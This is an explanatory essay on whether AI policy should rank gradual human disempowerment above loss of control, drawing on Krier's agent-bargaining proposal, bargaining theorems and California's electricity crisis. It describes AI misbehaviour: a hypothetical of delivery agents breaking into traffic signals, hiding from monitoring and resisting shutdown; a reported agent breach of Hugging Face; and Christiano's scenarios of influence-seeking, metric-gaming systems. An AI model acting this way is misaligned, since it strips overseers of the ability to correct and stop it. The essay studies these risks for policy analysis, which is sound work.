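# Should gradual human disempowerment take priority over loss of control in AI policy?

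## What is being ranked, and what does priority mean?

AI policy is the work of governments, and the bodies that advise them, on how people build and use artificial intelligence. It covers jobs, copyright, liability for accidents, military use and the market power of large firms, among other things. No parliament or ministry can work on all of this at once, so people in the field argue about which problems to address first. Two of the candidates concern humanity as a whole. One is loss of control, in which AI systems come to act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. There are also many implementation problems, which concern how to make an arrangement work, such as who starts with which right or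 how a market clears.

### Three ways for one city to go wrong

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind, imagines AI agents that haggle over road use. A delivery truck's agent sees a price for entering a street, and either pays the residents or takes another route. Suppose a city adopts something like this. Every household has a personal agent, an AI system that negotiates and acts for one person, and the taxi and delivery firms have agents of their own. Taxis pay to cut through residential streets and ambulances pass free. The council decides who holds which right at the start, sets the pricing rules and votes on changes that the agents propose. Here are three things that could happen next:

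1. The fee is wrong. The council gave drivers the starting right to the streets, so residents have to pay for quiet, and in the poorer streets they can't. People complain, a local journalist does the sums, and the council changes the rule. This is an implementation problem. It may do real harm for years before anybody fixes it.
2. The agents get away from their operators. A logistics firm trained its agents to cut delivery times. They find a way into the traffic-signal system, hide this from the firm's monitoring software, and go on running from copies on rented servers after the firm tries to shut them down. This is loss of control in miniature. (The term properly belongs to disasters on a far larger scale than one city's traffic lights.)
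3. The council only approves. The agents' proposals are good. In the first year the councillors argue over half of them. By the eighth they pass the whole list in one vote, because nobody on the staff can check the pricing model any more and the last few attempts to overrule it made the traffic worse. Each agent does what its owner asked, and the council keeps every legal power it ever had. Once ministries, firms and newspapers have gone the same way, that is gradual disempowerment.

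The cases differ in whether people can notice a fault and correct it. They can do both with the bad fee. They also notice the runaway agents, though perhaps late, but lack the means to stop them. The councillors of the eighth year still have the formal power to correct a fault, but they have lost the knowledge needed to use it and may not notice the fault at all. A bad fee is therefore harder to correct in that year, when nobody can read the formula, than it was in the first.

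### One premise, two conclusions

Much of the argument about priority starts from a premise that sounds like common sense: people can solve implementation problems as they arise. An optimist continues like this:

1. People can solve implementation problems as they arise.
2. The problems that AI brings are, at bottom, implementation problems.
3. So none of them needs special priority.

Somebody who worries about irreversible harm can accept the first line and end up elsewhere:

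1. People can solve implementation problems as they arise.
2. Some of the problems that AI may bring are of another kind, and nobody can repair them afterwards.
3. So attention should go to those, and the rest can wait its turn.

Both camps accept the first line, which doesn't rank the two risks. The ranking depends on the second line, where they disagree, and they can agree about the first for a long time without noticing that disagreement.

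Krier's view is close to the optimist's. He concedes that agents acting for citizens in politics could give local blockers a powerful tool, but he counts this among "mechanism design and governance challenges, not fundamental obstacles" (mechanism design means writing rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result). He makes two exceptions. He treats who starts with a right as a constitutional choice. And if a discovery let a single actor threaten civilization, say with an easily made pathogen, he wants the state to forbid its use outright, because no price would be appropriate. So he applies the other camp's argument to sudden catastrophes but not to the council. In his essay he calls the state that is to guarantee everyone's rights a "(gradually automated) state", and he means the automation as an improvement.

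*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, is an example of the second use. It sets aside lesser incidents on the grounds that catastrophic ones merit different treatment and urgency.

Both arguments overlook that solving problems "as they arise" takes attention, which is in short supply. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make this point about ordinary law in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In summer 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker and colleagues object that a United Nations panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model's alignment (the degree to which an AI system pursues what a stated person or body wants, here its developer). In their view, that sidelines "tried-and-tested corporate liability". If they are right,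 the familiar remedies work only when officials apply them, and a policy of attending solely to irreparable harms would leave too little attention for the repairs that the premise takes for granted.

### Where the two dangers come from

*What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, covers both the sudden and the slow danger. Christiano doubted the common picture of one malicious machine that surprises its makers, and described two other scenarios. Both assume that nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what people intend.

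In the first, society goes out "with a whimper". Machine learning is very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods and much worse at achieving the goals people hold. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and persuade a voter more easily than help him find out what is true. As institutions hand more work to such systems, the measures reflect the goals less and less, until law enforcement keeps its figures down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by recognising bad measures, improving them and adding ad hoc restrictions. Then the system grows too complex for human reasoning, and people leave the repairs to machines that are also optimising something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer in the meantime.

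In Christiano's scenario, the premise about implementation problems holds at first but later becomes false. He offered no data, so the passage can't show that repair will fail. It does reveal an unstated assumption behind "as they arise", which is that the people doing the repairs keep up with what they are repairing.

The second story ends "with a bang". Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, since performing well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the collapse. Christiano did not draw a firm line between the two stories. The second could follow from the first as a fast transition, and it could also happen without visible destruction,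 when military leaders give an order and find that the automated institution beneath them ignores it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the situation to delegating the world's work to 100 billion new employees and eventually being unable to reverse the change.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the slow danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* and dropped one of Christiano's assumptions. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed human labour and thought, so people could lose influence through modest, steady improvements in AI, without coordinated power-seeking by any system. They hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". This matters for any ranking because, if the slow danger came only from misaligned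 AI, alignment work would address both dangers and there would be little left to rank. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) has since treated gradual scenarios as a new class, distinct from accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control, and criticised the mechanisms in two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

### The narrow and the wide sense of "loss of control"

Ranking gradual disempowerment against loss of control makes sense only if they are different things, but the two terms are often used interchangeably in the literature.

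The most careful narrow definition of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence to which about 100 experts contributed. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had "no clear path to regaining control" as the second condition, so the newer wording explicitly includes cases where regaining control is possible but "extremely costly". A footnote in the 2026 edition narrows the subject further to *active* loss of control. The chapter on human autonomy covers *passive* loss, where broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it for decisions and other important functions of society.

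The council of the eighth year is a passive case, so it now falls under the autonomy chapter, which gives it little attention. That chapter deals mostly with individuals' critical thinking, trust in automated advice and attachment to chatbots. It does raise the possibility that such effects add up across economic and political systems and cross some threshold, but calls this "highly speculative". The narrow definition usefully separates the two dangers, but a minister who reads only the chapter on loss of control would find the slow one only in a footnote.

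Other sources use the term more broadly in two ways. The first is to include small, reversible events. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting incidents from public sources, notes that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control event, and cites a policy practitioner who considers the term "poorly defined to date". The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as a condition in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition doesn't require the condition to last, so one could argue that the Hugging Face breach was a brief loss of control, although it was not one under the 2026 safety report's wording because people stopped it.

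Loss of control can also be defined widely enough to include gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a heading for "gradual loss of control" and illustrates it with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues themselves write of "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization".

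There is a fair case for using "loss of control" to cover both problems. A citizen who no longer has any say may not care whether a machine took it suddenly or it was lost gradually. But this usage makes gradual disempowerment a kind of loss of control, so asking which should take priority is like asking whether drowning should take priority over accidents. It also hides disagreements. Two officials in the road-pricing city may both declare that loss of control comes first, though one wants to test whether each agent obeys a shutdown command and the other wants the council to keep employing people who can calculate a fair fee by hand. The agents could pass every shutdown test while the council loses those people. If "loss of control" refers only to the sudden, catastrophic form and "gradual disempowerment" to the slow one, the officials will find out that they disagree before they have spent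 the budget.

### What a first claim is a claim on

Giving a problem priority means giving it first claim on the next unit of a scarce resource, such as attention, money or legal effort. Other problems may still be important and may still receive most of the total. For example, a city can put its fire brigade first in line for new money while still spending far more on schools. Priority can also mean being dealt with first. A problem's rank may differ depending on which resource is being allocated or whether the question is about timing.

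Attention is scarcest at the highest level of policymaking. The UN panel has 40 members and the whole of AI to consider, and it could choose only one subject for its first brief. It chose the Hugging Face breach and published the brief in September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. That choice is much of what Tucker and colleagues dispute. They object to the emphasis, since the panel's own announcement gives neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report, made a similar complaint to Transformer. In *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that the use of AI to entrench monopolies, or politicians' hold on power, gets less attention than it deserves.

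The size of a danger doesn't settle how much money it should get, because the case for additional funding is weak if nobody knows what to spend it on. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That could be a reason to spend elsewhere, or a reason to fund research that might produce a plan.

The law already gives loss of control some priority. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk that companies under the code must assess and mitigate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the code's definition, which concerns humans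 losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The council could still shut down every agent in the city, so on a plain reading its decline would trigger no duty under the code, however far it went.

What to act on first depends on when each remedy stops being available, and only partly on how bad the problem is. The agents can't bargain without some starting right, so the city has to settle one before the first truck pays a fee, even though this isn't the gravest of the three problems. Keeping a few people who understand the pricing model is easy in the first year. In the eighth, the city would have to train them from nothing, against the advice of a system that has worked well. For loss of control, the timing has shifted with the evidence. The safety report of February 2026 judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it, but that decisions made now would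 shape whether later systems do. By September, the UN panel had found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. One drawback of waiting for a clearer signal, as Christiano pointed out in 2019, is that people who do well at catching small failures may get no medium-sized warning.

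## How would AI agents bargain over rights, and what does the proposal leave for later?

Who starts with the right to the road-pricing city's streets may matter less than one might think, according to an argument by the economist Ronald Coase that Krier builds on. Coase wrote in 1960 about externalities, the harms that one person's activity causes to others who had no say in it, such as smoke, noise or traffic.

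### A factory and its neighbour

Suppose a factory gains 100 by emitting smoke, and the smoke costs a neighbour 60. If the factory holds the right to emit, the neighbour would pay up to 60 to stop it, but the factory wants at least 100, so it emits. If the neighbour holds the right to clean air, the factory can offer him, say, 80 to accept the smoke. He agrees because 80 is more than 60, and the factory keeps 20. In both cases the factory emits and the two together are 40 better off than they would be without the smoke, but the neighbour is paid only if he holds the right.

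This is the Coase theorem. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of firms that replace their workers, bargaining can reach the best joint outcome without the government if rights are well defined and transaction costs are low enough. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. A lawmaker who accepts the theorem can be fairly relaxed about who gets which right.

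Now suppose the neighbour's loss is 120 and he has only 40 in cash. The smoke does 20 more harm than good. If the neighbour holds the right, the factory offers at most 100, he refuses, and the air stays clean. If the factory holds the right, he would have to pay at least 100 to stop the smoke, which he can't afford, so the factory emits. There were no transaction costs and neither side bargained badly, yet the outcome depended on who held the right. If the smoke were ruining 120 worth of crops, the neighbour could borrow the money and repay it from the harvest. But if the harm is that the smoke keeps his child awake, stopping it brings in no money to repay a loan, so no bank will lend to him.

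Krier accepts that who starts with a right can affect the outcome. He describes a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the money now. He also mentions the endowment effect, where people demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He claims that easy bargaining would leave people better off than blunt rules do, whoever starts with the right, and this can be true even if the initial assignment makes a difference.

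### What the agents would do

Krier thinks governments regulate externalities crudely because no planner can know what each household knows about itself. Bargaining would use that knowledge, but a whole neighbourhood can't sit down to negotiate over one leaf blower. AI agents perhaps could. His 2025 proposal has six parts:

1. Each person has an agent that learns her preferences from long use. It knows that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and that she would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to the trip.
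2. The agents put prices on externalities. A family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks on its street. Automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, replaces most lawsuits over small sums.
3. People pool their agents. Ten thousand residents can name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Homeowners who face a developer can form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least she would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.
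4. Owners who keep naming absurd prices lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they declare. Somebody who claims that his house is worth $10 million in order to block a building pays tax on $10 million. A group that vetoes a project also reimburses everyone else for what the veto cost them.
5. On community values, each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth, and the agents carry those preferences too.
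6. The state guarantees the framework. It defines property, runs the courts, enforces contracts and sets the outer limits on what agents may do.

Somebody still has to decide which disputes go to the market and which go to a vote. Krier says agents can switch between the two, but his main example could go to either. He gives neighbourhood character as a case for equal votes, yet calls a fight over an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood "a simple matter of economics". A developer would much prefer the market, where he can outbid people, and the residents may prefer the vote.

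The idea has since appeared in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. In it, Obadia (2026) describes a coming era in which agents faithfully represent people and cheaply negotiate and verify on their behalf.

### What Krier puts off, and his reasons

Krier acknowledges that much remains to be designed. In a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he called the vision mostly aspirational and said he hadn't thought about timelines. He could see agents managing calendars well within a couple of years, but he expected bargaining over noise to take longer because a city council would have to adopt the system and people would have to accept it.

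He would start with the default rights that already exist, which courts have spent centuries working out and democratic politics can change where they are wrong. In the interview he gave the example of a city with an 11 p.m. noise curfew. The city could keep that hour as the point when the right passes from the host of a party to the neighbour. Before eleven, a neighbour who wants quiet would pay the host, and after eleven a host who wants to continue the party would pay the neighbour.

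This works where a rule already exists. Benzell then asked about a colleague who doesn't wash, a case where no rule sets who owes whom. Krier called the question highly political and sided with the colleague, arguing that a smell does no real harm. The hosts disagreed about the harm. The example was more or less a joke, but any new externality raises the same difficulty. Krier relies on democratic systems to correct the rights, but describes those systems as slow and captured and hopes that agents will improve them. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether such systems do repair bad assignments of rights.

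Krier worries less about unequal means. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects agents to become just as cheap. Until then, the state could hand out vouchers for agents, much as it pays for public defenders. But phones, unlike agents, don't bargain against each other. When two agents divide a fixed sum, the result depends on which is better, however good both are. Krier mentioned an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which agents traded employees' belongings. He said he hadn't studied it closely, but as he remembered it, people with the stronger model got better deals and those with the weaker one didn't notice. He expects the advantage to shrink as models improve, though he granted that he doesn't know this empirically.

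A voucher for an agent also doesn't help the neighbour with 40 in cash, who would still be 60 short even with the best negotiator in the world. Krier considers giving everyone a basic allocation of computing credits to spend as they like. This comes closer to redistribution, but the neighbour would need enough credits, and the factory would have to want them as payment.

Krier calls alignment to the user the hardest part. He wants the agent to serve its user within limits that the law and the provider set, and he doesn't think anyone can guarantee that it will. In his view, asking for a solution to alignment is like asking, after the invention of writing, how to make sure that what people write is true. Institutions and competition do that work imperfectly, and users will drop agents that serve them badly. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics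 in the Age of Agentic AI*, give a reason for doubt. An agent may also reflect the aims of its developer, the platform or advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals", and the user can't easily see this. Competition punishes a disloyal agent only if its user finds out. (Whether even loyal agents would preserve people's influence is a further question.)

The state can also break its own promises. Krier takes this problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that nobody can enforce a contract against the sovereign, so those in power can't credibly promise not to exploit that power later. Krier's countermeasures are public records of agreements and automated audits of the government. These would make expropriation more embarrassing, but someone outside the government would still have to be able to act on the findings.

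Krier leaves catastrophic risks out of the scheme and wants the state to forbid them rather than price them. He concedes that readers who object that bargaining does nothing about biological or nuclear weapons are "not wrong", and adds that the agents can trade only because the state already protects people from violence.

### Three homeowners and an offer of 90

To address holdouts, Krier says that honesty is the smartest strategy in the bargaining club. An owner who overstates her minimum risks preventing the deal, and she gains nothing if it goes through because everyone receives the common price.

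Suppose a developer needs the consent of three owners and can pay at most 90, so he offers each of them 30. The least they would accept is 10, 10 and 50, which adds up to 70, so the project would create a gain of 20 for the four to share. Krier is right about honesty in this case, because the price stays at 30 whatever anybody enters, and an owner who would accept 10 has no reason to enter 25. But the third owner honestly enters 50, and the deal fails. To get his consent at a common price, the developer would have to pay everybody 50, or 150 in all.

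Paying each owner what she asks is an obvious repair, but it gives owners a reason to lie. If they ask for 10, 10 and 50, the developer pays those amounts and has 20 left. If the first owner asks for 25 instead, the total is 85, the deal still goes through, and she is 15 better off. The second owner can work this out too. If both ask for 25, the total is 100 and there is no deal, although all three owners wanted one.

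Krier's essay leaves open how the club sets its common price. If the common price is the highest entry, whoever makes that entry can gain by raising it. If the developer had been willing to pay 200, the third owner could have entered 60 instead of 50, and all three would have received 60.

One rule that secures both honesty and the deal is to pay each owner what remains of the 90 after subtracting the other two owners' minimums. The first owner gets 90 − 60 = 30, the second also gets 30, and the third gets 90 − 20 = 70. As long as the deal goes through, the minimum an owner reports doesn't affect her own payment, so she gains nothing by lying, and all three are happy to accept. But the payments total 130 and the developer has only 90, so someone else has to provide the other 40.

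### Why better software doesn't fix this

The same trouble arises with only two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer who bargain over one object, where neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally, a procedure for this would have four properties:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
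- Each side does best by being honest.
- Both take part willingly.
- The payments balance, so no outsider has to put in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in general no procedure has all four. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) states the conditions: the two valuations are private and independent of each other, and their possible ranges overlap. (If everyone knew that the buyer valued the object at more than 60 and the seller at less, a fixed price of 60 would do.)

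Suppose the buyer's value is 80 and the seller's is 50. Each will be honest if their own offer can't change the price they pay or receive, so the buyer pays the seller's ask of 50 and the seller receives the buyer's bid of 80. They trade, and an outsider has to supply the missing 30, which is the whole gain from the trade.

Larger markets can avoid this problem with little loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* describes a method by the economist R. Preston McAfee that finds the efficient number of trades, drops the least valuable one if necessary, and sets the prices from the excluded pair's bids. Everyone else has a reason to be honest, the payments balance, and the market loses at most one trade of little value. That would suit a city with hundreds of drivers and hundreds of parking spaces, but it wouldn't help a developer who needs all three houses, because the building can't go ahead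 if one owner is dropped. The asthma example has a similar problem, since one truck dirties the air for every household on the street. If each household can refuse, every trip needs all of them to agree.

Adding people makes unanimity much harder. Suppose the minimum each owner would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, and a developer offers each owner 30. The average minimum is 25, so with enough owners the project is almost certainly worth doing. But each owner has only a 60% chance of accepting. Three owners all accept about 22% of the time, and ten owners about 0.6% of the time.

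An equal split is a crude rule, but when everyone has to agree and values are private and independent, even clever software can't find a rule that reliably gets large groups to accept efficient deals. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that, under mild conditions, the probability of agreement in such cases goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the deal is efficient. Roughly, one owner among thousands hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so she risks little by exaggerating what she needs in order to agree. Krier's 10,000 residents may be able to form a coalition in a nanosecond, but they would still have this problem when agreeing on a price.

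Even when communication is easy, owners have a reason to hide their minimum, the lowest payment they would accept. Giving each owner an agent that knows her minimum doesn't change this if the agent works for her. Krier wants a "tireless, personal advocate", and a good advocate for an owner with a minimum of 10 would ask for 25. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) also say in *The Coasean Singularity* that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices. Software could instead try to estimate people's minimums from their behaviour, but Krier wants encryption to keep such data private. He has good reason to, since a developer who knew every minimum could pay each owner exactly that and keep the whole gain.

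His remedy for holdouts, the tax on declared prices, makes exaggeration expensive. In the usual design, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, the owner must also sell to anyone who pays the declared price, which stops people from declaring too little. Krier mentions only the tax. Without the duty to sell, an owner can declare a low price for years and raise it when a developer turns up. But that duty could force her to sell a home she never offered for sale, which is hard to reconcile with Krier's promise that the club works "without surrendering property rights". The tax also falls on honest people. The owner whose minimum really is 50 pays five times as much as the neighbours whose minimum is 10. Reimbursing the public for a veto brings back the original problem of exaggeration, because the people claiming the money are the ones who know how much they lost.

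These results don't defeat the proposal, because the theorems apply to any voluntary procedure, including the ones people use now, and a council that bans all building doesn't know anybody's minimum either. The theorems also have limits. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that money is worth the same to a person however much of it she has. Efficient trade then becomes possible in some cases, for instance when people's preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. It's a little surprising that wealth effects can help, since the neighbour's lack of money made bargaining fail in the factory example.

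The theorems show that somebody has to choose which property to give up. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) makes this point about negotiations over retrofitting buildings, where the useful question is "which property to relax, and at what price". With the three owners, the city can let the project fail, force the third owner to accept 30, or raise 40 from taxpayers. Krier would call this a problem of mechanism design, and it is, but the design includes deciding whom to overrule or charge, and people have to be in a position to make that decision.

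### What economists expect from markets full of agents

Agents could do a lot of good in most trade, which isn't like the sale of three houses to one developer. Shahidi and colleagues describe the likely gains. An agent can search everything on sale instead of the first page of results. It doesn't get tired, so it can run many negotiations at once and start early, for example by bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. It can steer its user away from phone contracts that make money when she misjudges how much she will call. It can also make better market designs practical. One long-known procedure for matching workers with employers produces stable matches, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. The procedure requires everyone to rank all the options, which people rarely have the patience to do, but an agent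 could produce the ranking from a few paragraphs of description.

They also expect new frictions. When an application takes no effort to write, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick the right person. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes the same trade-off, in which agents make Coasean bargaining possible but their numbers create new coordination problems. Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. One person can also pose as many people, which in Krier's scheme could mean extra votes or several shares of a club's payment, so the agents would need a reliable way to check who is a real and separate person.

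Much depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring along from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers the way a bowling alley lends shoes. The lent agent is convenient and knows the platform well, but it may steer people towards whatever suits the platform. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild predicts that the market will probably move towards agents that consumers control. But he warns that platforms can block this shift by refusing to let outside agents communicate with theirs, which keeps switching costs high. Krier assumes switching costs close to zero in his case for loyal agents, so his argument depends on an open market that platforms may be able to prevent.

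Rothschild also complains that researchers tend to compare agents with an all-knowing ideal when they should compare them with the people the agents would replace. That's a fair point in Krier's favour, because people often don't know what they want until somebody helps them work it out, and an agent might be good at that. Rothschild adds that agents that close deals need stricter testing than agents that only list options, because a misunderstanding then costs money. Krier's street agents would need the stricter testing, since they would be closing deals all day. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

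A priced externality of this kind already exists. Agents that read websites impose costs on the owners, and Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, now lets owners charge agents for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues also note that a capable agent can pass for a human visitor, in which case it presumably pays nothing.

Readers raised related worries in comments on Krier's essay on the site of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute. One pointed out that some transaction costs are useful, since the effort of applying for a job shows that the applicant wants it. Krier says little about this. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce such costs deliberately, for example by charging for each post. Another reader feared that people with stronger agents would cheat the payment system. Krier's answer is escrow, reputation and, ultimately, the courts, which would have to be able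 to follow what the agents did. A third argued that bargaining on this scale would hit bottlenecks, that suppliers often have no interest in haggling with every customer, and that society would need large intermediary institutions. Krier partly agrees, since he suggests that agents could pool preferences by neighbourhood or city.

One reader's verdict on a world with prices on everything was "Humans *hate* it." Benzell put a version of this objection to Krier in the interview, describing a video game in which citizens fill in a questionnaire, an algorithm computes the best policy, and the state calls the result democracy. Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable. He said he had never meant every part of life to become a transaction, and that reciprocity and civic participation are worth keeping. In his view, each person should choose where to use her own judgment and where to delegate,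 and social norms will have to develop around that. He didn't say what would keep people from delegating a little more each year.

The pace of automation is a harder case for bargaining than noise or traffic. *The AI Layoff Trap* models a firm that saves on wages by replacing workers, who then spend less, which hurts every other firm. All the firms would do better if they slowed down together, but each gains by automating regardless of what the others do. The paper concludes that even costless negotiation wouldn't fix this, partly because rivals can't observe or verify how far a firm has automated. Krier could answer that agents are good at verification, and that a binding agreement might become possible if they could audit each other's firms. The firms would then have to show a competition authority that their agreement to slow automation wasn't a cartel.

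## Are badly assigned rights and badly designed markets repaired afterwards?

Krier would start from the rights people already have and let democratic politics correct the bad ones. Governments assigned rights badly and designed bad markets long before AI agents existed, and how they responded to those mistakes gives some idea of how reliable democratic correction is.

### Why it can make sense to wait

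The main argument for fixing rules later is that their effects are hard to know in advance. The council of the road-pricing city can't know how many drivers will detour through the next district until it has charged a fee for a few months. If it writes detailed rules now for agents that will exist in five years, it has to guess what they will do. A wrong guess is hard to correct, because firms build their businesses around the rule and then lobby to keep it. So a government may do better to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it, which also helps with failures that nobody predicted.

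The best-known argument of this kind about AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They argue that AI will change society only as fast as people adopt it, which is much slower than laboratories improve it. In slides on the argument, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method (a language model), the products built on it (a code editor that uses one), early adoption (individuals start making simple apps with the editor) and later adaptation. If the large effects arrive only at the last stage, institutions have time to watch and adjust.

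*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, summarises the resulting policy advice as reducing uncertainty and meeting catastrophic risks mainly with resilience. Drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. A review in Jotwell, a legal scholarship journal, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that exist today, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

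Another critic, writing on the forum LessWrong in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In a companion guide published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. That answers people who took the word as a put-down, but it doesn't really answer the LessWrong post, which is about whether the past is a good guide at all.

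If change is slow, institutions have time to make repairs, but they still have to use it. California had almost two years to fix its badly designed electricity market and did not fix it in time.

### California's electricity market

In 1996 California passed a law to lower electricity prices by making power producers compete. *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how it worked. Three large private utilities, which served almost three-quarters of the state's users, had to sell half of their fossil-fuel power stations, and eventually sold all of them. They then bought about half of their power on a new wholesale market for immediate delivery, and the rules discouraged them from signing long-term contracts. The law also froze the price that households paid until 2002, or until a utility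 had recovered certain old costs. This looked safe because the western states had about 20% more generating capacity than they needed.

Suppose the frozen price leaves a utility 6 cents for a unit of power that costs 15 cents on the wholesale market. The utility loses 9 cents on every unit it buys there, and it has to keep buying because it isn't allowed to drop customers. The customers still pay the old price, so they have no reason to turn down the air conditioning. Demand stays high, which keeps the wholesale price high. The utility goes on losing money until its suppliers begin to doubt that it can pay them.

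California's electricity market opened at the end of March 1998. Its own monitors began reporting concerns that August, and in June 1999 a surveillance committee recommended giving the utilities more freedom to sign long-term contracts. But California ISO's *2009 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2010), from the non-profit company that runs the grid, estimates that wholesale prices in 1998 and 1999 were less than 1% above what full competition would have produced. A legislator who read the warnings and looked at the prices could easily have concluded that the problems weren't urgent.

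In the early summer of 2000, the weather was hot, the economy was growing, less water was available for hydropower, and gas prices were rising. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) found that spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Some of this paid for more expensive fuel, which no market design could have prevented. But sellers could also push prices up, and *Restructured Electricity Markets* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded that the market's design enabled them to do so. California ISO estimated that prices in 2000 and 2001 included a mark-up of almost 30 to 40%. Joskow's *California's Electricity Crisis* (2001) reports that wholesale power for immediate delivery cost on average ten times as much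 in the first four months of 2001 as it had in 1998 and 1999.

San Diego shows how a quick correction can go wrong. Its utility had recovered its old costs by July 1999, so the price freeze no longer applied there. In June 2000 its customers were paying three times as much as the summer before, and they used less electricity. Farmer and colleagues think that even a small drop in use, like San Diego's, would have spared the state some of the disruption. But the customers were angry, and in September the state froze their prices again at the 1996 level. The state took about three months to respond to the people hurt by high prices, but its response removed one of the few things reducing demand.

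Repairs to the market itself took longer. Federal regulators imposed a loose price control in December 2000. Rolling blackouts followed in January and March 2001, and Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the three utilities, went bankrupt in April. A price cap for all the western states came only in June, a year after prices had risen sharply. Wolak (2003), in *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis*, blames federal decisions for letting a solvable problem become a disaster. He chaired the surveillance committee, so he isn't neutral, but he had seen more of the market than most. Prices fell in July, but the weather was mild and gas had become cheaper, so it's hard to say how much the cap contributed.

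The emergency measures also created costs. From January 2001 the state bought power on the utilities' behalf and signed contracts lasting up to 20 years. By that summer the market price was far below the contract price. According to testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *State Power Rates High, Panel Told*, Californians were still paying an extra $3 billion a year for electricity in January 2003. The same month, the Public Policy Institute of California (2003) described the sector as "in disarray" and urged the state's leaders to agree on what should replace the old design.

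Repairing California's electricity market took more than eight years. The wholesale auction for next-day power had closed in January 2001, and California ISO (2009) announced its successor on April 1, 2009. The new market had about 3,000 pricing points instead of three zones. Prices that year were close to the competitive level, although California ISO warns that it had also changed how it measured this.

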